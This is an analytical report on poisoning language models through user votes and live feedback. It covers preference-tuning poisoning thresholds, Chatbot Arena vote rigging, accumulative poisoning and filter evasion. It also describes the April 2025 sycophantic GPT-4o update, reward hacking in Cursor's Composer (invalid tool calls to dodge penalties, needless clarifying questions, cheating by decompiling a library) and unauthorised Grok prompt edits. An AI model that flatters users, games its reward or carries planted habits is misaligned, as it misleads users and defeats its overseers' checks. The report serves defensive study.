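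The attacker's share of the data matters more when the goal is to damage the model as a whole. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here every clean document strengthens the ability the attacker is trying to damage, much as every honest request helps hold the centroid in place.

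### How much poison preference tuning needs

Another frequently quoted comparison is that an attacker must poison 4% of the data under PPO but only 0.5% under DPO. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that trains the language model to score well on a reward model. Both figures appear in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which took the PPO figure from earlier work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr. The dataset had 42,537 examples, so 0.5% is about 212 and 4% is about 1,700.

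The two figures are for different attackers. The attacker who needed to poison only 0.5% of the examples had trained a clean copy of the model, calculated which examples influenced it most, and poisoned those. With randomly chosen examples, an attack on DPO required poisoning 4% to 5%, about the same as for PPO. Choosing the most influential examples had not helped against PPO. The advantage also depends on knowing which model is being attacked, because the most influential examples for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. A member of the public who votes on a commercial chatbot can't calculate which examples are most influential.

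Both figures also assume that the attacker can add a trigger to the prompts. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse the preferences in about 25% of the data, or more than 10,000 examples, to make the model more harmful in general, even when they chose the examples by influence. The attack that produced insecure code used only 200 votes, but it aimed for a single bad habit in one kind of program. Trying to make the model give harmful answers on every topic meant working against thousands of honest preferences that taught the opposite.

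### What a provider could do

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the voting attack or a defence tested against it. The evidence for possible defences comes from related systems.

If only five votes per account counted in each round of training, an attacker who needed 200 votes in one round would need 40 accounts instead of one. The best evidence on such limits comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), an attacker could recognise a model's answers with more than 95% accuracy and change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. In one simulation, moving a model from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes but 18,000 prompts, because the attacker had to wait for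 the site to offer that model. Limits on each account's activity, along with logins and tests for bots, therefore make such an attack considerably harder. These measures would protect an ordinary chatbot less, because every prompt goes to the model that the attacker wants to change.

A daily limit on votes that stops one attack can also fail against a more efficient one. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) thought that daily limits could stop attacks that needed more than 10,000 votes, but then found a method that needed only hundreds. It works because Chatbot Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote on any two models slightly affects the rest. At 50 votes a day, an attacker would need 200 days to cast 10,000 votes but only ten to cast 500. For preference tuning, a provider might do better to cap each account's share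 of the votes on a subject, and to ignore votes on subjects where only a handful of accounts have voted. This follows from the reasoning about share above, but it is untested.

The attack relies on prompts that dictate the answer, so the provider could exclude such prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommended checking prompts for tampering, because attacks without a trigger needed much more data. A filter for particular phrases would probably fail, since Hillel and colleagues' attack worked just as well when they used several wordings. The provider could instead discard votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. That would catch the invented animal in any wording, but it would also discard many honest votes on editing and summarising. It would miss the insecure code, because the model wrote most of that code itself.

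Content filters have a poor record against attackers who adapt. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to feed abuse to chatbots that retrained on their conversations, and got it past the filters by slightly altering the text. Such filters have even less to detect in a calm, false sentence about an animal or a share price.

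If only paid raters can submit feedback, the provider knows who they are and can check their work. But each rater has far more influence than a member of the public. A rater who supplied 1% of the 42,537 examples in the DPO study would control about 425, twice the number needed for the attack in that study, though the rater could not pick the most influential examples from the whole set. Souly and colleagues pointed out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data. No study seems to have compared paid raters with public votes under attack.

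Delaying the use of votes gives the provider time to look for poisoning, but the available tests are weak. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. One filter removed the 10% of examples that the model fitted worst, and others looked for unusual clusters in the model's internal calculations. All missed most of the poisoned examples. Removing the examples that the model fitted *best* caught about 60% of the poisoned examples chosen for their influence on the model, but far fewer of those chosen at random.

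Training a trial model on a suspicious batch of votes alone can mislead. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the poisoned lists did nothing until they were mixed with clean ones. It would be safer to train one model on the full mixture and another on the same mixture without the suspicious votes, then ask both about the subjects those votes concern. This requires two training runs for each batch, which would be more practical for a provider that retrains every few months than for one that retrains every few hours.

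Researchers have also tried to make preference tuning itself less sensitive to bad data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences, and notes a lack of defences against attacks aimed at a particular behaviour. *TPO* (2026) reversed between 10% and 40% of the preferences and measured average accuracy. A hundred votes about one animal would barely affect that average, so success on this test is weak evidence that a method would stop the voting attack. The voting attacker also adds new examples rather than reversing other users' preferences.

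If poisoned data gets through, later training on clean data removes its effects only slowly. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor weakened over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on 10,000 clean examples of mathematical reasoning reduced the success rate of an implanted behaviour but left it above 50%, and made the model worse at its intended tasks. Rolling the model back and retraining it without the bad votes would probably work better, if the operator can identify them.

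### How laboratories use raw votes

The risk to a real service depends on how votes are handled before training, and companies publish little about this. OpenAI has confirmed that it used ratings from ChatGPT users in training, but has not said how many it used or how much one account could contribute. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from Anthropic's Claude, warns of bad incentives "if such feedback is used to train preference models", which leaves open whether Anthropic does so. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about their attack and acknowledged that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

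*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by a team that runs a chatbot in production, is one of the few detailed accounts of training with user votes. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, but found their predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, and seldom gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question. After an experiment failed, the team kept the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

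This indirect use would probably weaken the attack that plants false facts, though the team adopted it for other reasons. If the candidates are answers to ordinary prompts and the model never describes wags as real animals, no candidate will make that claim, so the ranking can't promote it. The ranking could still promote insecure code, because the model may already produce some among its candidates.

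For most services, outsiders don't even know what proportion of votes is used in training. If a provider trains on all of them, one persistent user might cast the 200 votes that led the model to write insecure code in the experiment. If it samples one vote in a hundred, the same attack would take about 20,000 votes.

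## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that was trained on user ratings

OpenAI is one of the few companies to have described what happened when it trained on users' votes. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within five days. The training had newly included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other changes. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

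Neither account mentions an attack. The fault arose from ordinary users' votes and from OpenAI's own decisions about how to use them.

### How the update weakened the restraint on flattery

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer on matters such as correctness, safety, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on user votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

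Two changes that look harmless separately can together make a model favor flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the vote signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If votes carry 30% of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. Another change, such as new training data, then adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total. With that change alone, the honest answer would still score higher, 0.8 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI tested many adjustments independently before combining them, so only tests of the combined model could have revealed such a fault.

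OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model without the votes, which would have tested their effect directly. The votes probably contributed a good deal, but nobody outside the company can say how much. It is also unclear how new their use was, since the first account describes votes as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models.

### Why the checks let it through

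The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tested these on some users, and the version known internally as HH did best.

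The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the release process.

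The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly measured whether the model would help malicious users cause harm. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A model that praised a bad business plan could still pass all of them.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. It looked at votes, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

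This test could not have caught the fault, because it measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. Suppose a user's approval of an answer is its usefulness plus its flattery. A model with 5 points for usefulness and none for flattery scores 5, while a model with 4.5 for usefulness and 1 for flattery scores 5.5. Adding more users would make both scores more precise but wouldn't separate usefulness from flattery. Running the test for longer might not have helped either, since people came back more often to the flattering model. OpenAI needed a measure that flattery could not improve, such as how often the model endorsed plans that experts had judged to be bad.

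The expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, were the only people in the process who could report a fault that nobody had thought to measure. According to OpenAI, some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a stronger account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning and released the model anyway because users in the trial liked it.

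If an attacker had used coordinated votes to reward flattery and produced the same model, the model would have passed the same checks, because the checks covered the model and not where the votes came from. A campaign about a single subject, like the simulated ones in the previous section, would have been harder to catch, because the testers would have noticed it only if they happened to ask about that subject.

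The case does not show how many votes an attacker would have needed. The shift towards flattery probably reflected the tastes of a great many users, which one person with a few hundred accounts could not easily imitate. The case also did not test any screening OpenAI may have had for suspicious accounts, because honest voters would have passed it.

### Detection, stopgap and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive", but does not warn about flattery. By the next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

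| Stage | When | Time since the rollout finished |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the fault was clear to staff | Sunday 27 April | About 2 days |
| Stopgap: OpenAI changed the system prompt | Late on Sunday 27 April | 2 to 3 days |
| Full reversal: every user had an earlier model | Late on Tuesday 29 April | 4 to 5 days |

OpenAI wrote that the new system prompt was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but published no measurement of its effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests of a later model, acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and instructions can't simply switch it off.

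OpenAI began the rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It finished the rollback for free users overnight and for paying users later on Tuesday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* confirmed that everyone had an older version by late that day. The model therefore stayed in use for about two days after staff had recognised the fault, even though a saved checkpoint was ready.

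The two days of monitoring came after everybody had the update. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% of users, it would have exposed at most about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. That many users could still have produced plenty of complaints. If one user in 100,000 complained publicly, 25 million users would produce 250 complaints, while a trial with 50,000 users would most likely produce none. This may partly explain why the public found within a day or so what the small trial had missed.

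The rollback also removed only part of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI returned to a late March version, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman had blamed "the last couple of" updates, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because GG combined many changes in one checkpoint, and removing it would also have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. People had been using this milder sycophantic version for a month before Altman's post, and GPT-4o remained the default until August.

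The delay mattered because flattery could harm people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Their article does not tie these cases to particular versions of the model, so we can't tell from it how much harm the April update did.

In a letter dated 9 December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned OpenAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) noted that they asked the companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs. A list of proposals from Georgetown Law (2025) had suggested, as an example, responding to high-risk outputs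 within 24 hours. OpenAI's new prompt would have met that deadline if it were counted from when staff recognised the fault, but not if it were counted from the update's release.

### What OpenAI has changed since

In its second account, on 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, run an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

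OpenAI has done most to improve its measurements. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI also began measuring sycophancy in A/B tests, and early results showed 69% less of it among free users and 75% less among paying users. This addresses the gap in testing that had allowed the April update to be released. But a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn forms of flattery that the score does not detect, much as the April update learned to win users' votes. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomed the improvement but warned that subtler flattery could be more dangerous because users would not notice it.

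OpenAI then widened the range of behaviour it tested. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test set for emotional reliance. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* describes a check that the company piloted in March 2026. The new model rewrites the last answer in recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and software labels the new answers for safety problems. *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports a similar check. Such checks let staff see how a model would answer typical requests before release, but they find only the problems that the labels cover.

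OpenAI has partly kept its promise about small updates. It announced several changes to ChatGPT's tone between January and May 2026, but mostly without listing known limitations. No opt-in alpha phase appears in its release notes up to May 2026, though OpenAI may have run one without listing it there.

The same notes record two later mistakes. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. On 10 January 2026 it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent on answers at its "Extended" thinking setting, and it restored the setting 25 days later, on 4 February. Users have much less to complain about when answers are slightly less thorough than when they contain absurd praise.

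OpenAI has also continued to release models despite some warnings from its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, describes long simulated conversations designed to provoke unsafe answers. In those about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the June version to 90.1%. OpenAI released the update because a trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This was a better reason than it had in April 2025, because the trial measured harmful answers and not just approval. But such answers may be too rare for a trial to detect a change, and OpenAI gave no figures from this one. The card has no section on sycophancy, even though OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) advertised a model that would correct users when agreeing was not useful.

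A subtle error in a reward signal can last for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as it had before GPT-5.1 came out, but the increase did not seem alarming. Months later they traced it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward favoured answers containing the creature words.

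The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused model-written answers as training examples. It retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after first measuring the problem. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees soon noticed goblins in that model's answers too. They added an instruction to suppress the goblins to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Goblins are easy to notice, and nobody was trying to hide them. A deliberate change of similar size to something less noticeable, such as which software package a model recommends, could plausibly last longer.

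## Cursor's coding model, retrained every five hours on user behaviour

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new checkpoints of its coding model, Composer, on a five-hour cycle. At that pace, a company could have released nine more checkpoints in the two days that OpenAI's staff needed to recognise the flattery in ChatGPT. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains the model, which reads files, runs commands and edits code in a programmer's project. Cursor uses reinforcement learning with rewards based on how people react to Composer while they work, so users don't have to press a thumbs-up button.

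### The loop

The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and runs the new checkpoint through its test suites. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that picks a model for them. Anyone whose sessions enter the training data is therefore submitting corrections, mostly without meaning to.

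Cursor had already used this method on Tab, an autocomplete model that runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. At that rate, each step could draw on 25 to 33 million requests.

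It is unclear whether Cursor still retrains any model every five hours. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor by late August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. SpaceX's AI unit had already trained a new version of Grok with Cursor in July. On 30 November, Cursor's editor became Grok Build but kept the software that connects its models to a programmer's tools, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

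### Why the data must be fresh

Tab's training shows why the age of the data matters. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the user can jump to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

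Cursor trains towards this reward with a *policy gradient* method. The model varies its actions, and training makes each action more or less likely according to the reward it earned. The weights move in the direction given by the average of

reward × gradient of ln(probability of the action),

where the gradient is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The average is correct only for actions that come from the model in training. Researchers call such data *on-policy*. After an update the model is a different one, and Cursor has to release it to see how people react to it.

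Jackson and colleagues warned that training on old data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose Composer asks a clarifying question in 5% of tasks, all of them ambiguous, and users respond well. Training then raises the rate to 30%, and many of the extra questions annoy people. The old data contain only the welcome questions, so another round of training on that data would raise the rate further. Fresh data would include the annoyed users' reactions.

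This is a good reason to collect reactions soon after each update, but not to give every update to everyone. Cursor could release a checkpoint to just enough users to fill a batch. It can also get fresh data without any users, by training in simulated coding sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes sending new weights to the simulation after every training step, so the model may change halfway through a task. Cursor also wanted live data because it found people much harder to simulate than computers.

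How often the model can be retrained also depends on the number of users. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. A smaller service would have to wait longer to collect one, or train on smaller batches in which each user had more influence.

### What user feedback improved

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

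Cursor reported that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5 among Auto users, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. It did not publish the starting rates, the number of users or the length of the tests. If 80% of edits had remained before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring the figure to about 82%. These gains are useful for a product with many users, and they show the value of learning from those users. But the tests did not compare a five-hour loop with a weekly one, so they do not show how much of the gain came from retraining quickly.

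People can also tell a model things it can't work out for itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend asked models to revise faulty answers with and without a user's comment. In 1,000 cases from real chats, the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The software that judged these fixes agreed poorly with a human check. It also counted a problem as fixed if the new answer addressed the comment, which favoured revisions made with the comment.

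A cleaner test used 2,000 answers into which the researchers had inserted errors, such as swapping cause and effect. The large model fixed 86% of the answers without help and 96% when a comment explained the correction. In a smaller sample, telling the model only that something was wrong raised its success rate to 90%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. In the real chats, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. An operator who relies on AI judges to approve new checkpoints may therefore miss some of the improvements that users asked for, although the study tested revisions within a conversation rather than training.

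*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that promoting answers users had praised and suppressing those they had criticised could also make a model worse. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Using the content of users' complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed some of the disappointing results to biased automated judges, but even if they are right, praise for a harmful answer would still be a poor training signal.

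### Two ways Composer avoided penalties

Cursor's rewards had gaps of their own. Composer sometimes avoided a bad reward without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

One gap involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. This can happen even though a discarded example carries no reward. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a valid attempt 98% of the time and an invalid call 2% of the time. Most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so invalid calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues did not explain how they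 noticed the problem.

The other gap concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making an edit. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, while asking a question earns 0. Tab's reward has the same structure, but an autocomplete model should stay silent when it is unsure, whereas a Composer user has asked for a change. Because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues did not specify, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

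Cursor has not published how long either fault lasted or how many checkpoints contained it. Frequent releases can hide a gradual fault if staff compare each checkpoint only with the one before. Suppose a test raises an alarm when the editing rate falls by 3%, and each release lowers it by 1%. After 20 releases, or about four days, the rate would be 18% lower with no alarm. Comparing each release with a fixed checkpoint from before the decline would raise the alarm at the fourth release. Once staff understand the fault, however, the fast loop lets them correct the reward and begin releasing repaired checkpoints the same day.

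### Would users expose an attacker?

Jackson and colleagues argued that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

The argument is plausible for faults that people can see and dislike. But Cursor said that monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and did not mention user complaints. Staff can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that automated monitoring agents caught a later model cheating while it was being trained to rebuild deleted features. The model had recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file and decompiled a library to reconstruct its interface.

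An attacker could choose a fault that looks like good work. Code that skips a security check, like the code a few hundred votes taught a small model to write, usually runs without trouble. If the reward counts edits that users keep, then once an attacker has started the habit, honest programmers who overlook the missing check could reinforce it.

The attacker could also make the fault rare. If Composer recommended a malicious package in one session in 100,000, complaints from every affected user would raise the rate of dissatisfied messages by at most 0.001 percentage points. Someone would have to read the individual complaints to find the problem.

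Large batches make it harder for one person to change the model's general behaviour, but "billions of tokens" may come from only tens of thousands of sessions. If a session averages 100,000 tokens, five billion tokens represent 50,000 sessions. An attacker with 500 accounts, each running one session per cycle, would supply 1% of the batch. If those sessions all used an obscure programming library, they could be almost the only ones in the batch that did. Nobody has published an estimate of how many sessions it would take to implant a habit in Composer.

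### How a model can pass its tests before collapsing

Testing each checkpoint shows how well it works now, but not how it will respond to the next update. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this gap. An ordinary poisoning attack lowers a model's accuracy a little with each update, which gives staff time to notice and stop the training. The accumulative attack prepares the model over many updates while keeping its accuracy in the normal range. A single further update, on a *trigger batch*, then makes accuracy collapse.

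After a small update on a batch, the model's error on test data changes by approximately

−β(g_test · g_batch),

where β is the step size and the two g terms are the gradients of the error on the test data and on the batch. In normal training the gradients point in broadly similar directions, so their product is positive and learning from the batch also reduces the test error. During the preparation, the attacker moves the weights to a place where the test error is almost unchanged but the product for the trigger batch is strongly negative. An accuracy test measures the error and not this product, so the prepared model looks healthy. The trigger batch can even consist of clean data.

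The most striking result came from a simulation of *federated learning*, in which participants train a model on their own devices and send in changes to its weights. The model sorted small images into ten classes. Without preparation, one poisoned update reduced its accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. After 1,000 preparatory updates, accuracy was still 82.09%, but one update on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%.

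Attackers in that simulation altered the weight changes directly, which Cursor's users can't do. Pang and colleagues also tested online learning, where the attacker could only alter the training pictures. When the attacker altered every picture during the preparation, the final update reduced accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points. Without preparation, a poisoned batch reduced it by 1 to 3 points. When the attacker poisoned only 10% of each batch, accuracy fell by about 2 to 6 points after preparation.

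Even these smaller effects required an attacker who could see the model's current state and calculate each alteration from it. Composer users control their own prompts and reactions but can't see the weights or the rest of the batch. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, so an attacker could practise on that model. But Cursor's later training changed the weights, so an attack designed for Kimi K2.5 may work poorly on Composer 2.

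Limiting the size of each contribution helped, as the federated results show.

| Maximum size of each weight change | Accuracy after one poisoned update, no preparation | Accuracy after preparation and one clean update |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 41% | 22% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 | 83% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 81% |

*Results from Pang and colleagues for one strength of each attack. Accuracy was about 83% before any poisoning.*

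A limit of 10 gave considerable protection against the ordinary attack but very little against the prepared one. The strictest limit nearly stopped both, but stronger versions of the prepared attack still reduced accuracy to 77%. Strict limits also slowed the model's learning.

As a further protection, Cursor tests each updated checkpoint before release. A checkpoint whose accuracy had collapsed would almost certainly fail, and users would keep the previous one. But that previous checkpoint would still be the prepared one, so if staff only discarded the failed update and continued, another batch might set off the same collapse. They would need a checkpoint from before the preparation began, and they could not tell from the test scores when that was.

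A sudden collapse would therefore threaten Cursor's ability to keep updating the model more than its users. A narrow habit that never lowers a test score could do more harm, because Cursor would release the model with that habit.

### Which safeguards Cursor has described

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported an attack on Cursor's training loop. This is only weak evidence that the loop is safe, since a successful attack of the kind described above might go unnoticed. Cursor's publications describe some of its protections in detail but omit others.

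| Safeguard | What Cursor has described | What it has not described |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches | Billions of tokens per cycle | The largest share that one user or group can supply |
| Tests before release | CursorBench and other suites, with a check for significant regressions | The size of drop that blocks a release, or any test for poisoning |
| Limited release | Checkpoints served through Auto, and A/B tests of Composer 1.5 | Whether each checkpoint goes to a small group before the rest |
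| Monitoring | Tracking of how often Composer edits code | How quickly staff detect a fault |
| Influence caps and account checks | Nothing | Whether they exist |
| Rollback | Nothing specific to the live loop | How long Cursor keeps old checkpoints and when it restores one |

The test suites are fairly broad. CursorBench uses tasks from the company's own engineers, with a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, following instructions, code quality and interruptions. Another checks that the model does not edit code when a user has only asked a question, but a model that never edited code might also do well on it. Because CursorBench reflects the work of one company, it could also miss bad behaviour involving software that Cursor's engineers seldom use.

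In March 2026, Cursor was considering two changes that would affect how quickly Composer could learn from its users and how much any one of them could influence it. The first was giving Composer longer tasks. People would check its work every few hours or less often, so the company expected fewer but clearer reactions. Batches would take longer to fill, or contain fewer judgements. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Most outsiders would be unable to contribute training data to a version trained on the sessions of 200 employees, but a single employee, or someone with that employee's password, could supply a far larger share of the data than any one user of the public model could.

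## System prompts and saved memories that take effect at once

A new system prompt or saved memory can change a model's behaviour on the next request, because the model reads the text each time and its weights don't need to change. OpenAI relied on this speed for its stopgap against ChatGPT's flattery. Cursor, by contrast, took about five hours to turn users' reactions into a new checkpoint.

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that fine-tuning is a poor tool for an impulsive chief executive because it often takes weeks or months. The most flagrant abuses so far have therefore come through the prompt. Training also gives staff time to test the new checkpoint, whereas a text edit takes effect at once unless the operator imposes a delay.

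### Grok's unapproved instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. xAI said in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that Grok stopped doing this within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of the replies. xAI gave no explanation until late on Thursday.

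An xAI employee had made the change, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The company already required a review of prompt changes, but it admitted that the process "was circumvented in this incident" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

This was the second time in three months that one person had been able to change what Grok told the public. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces a deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help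 and had not asked anyone to confirm it.

xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

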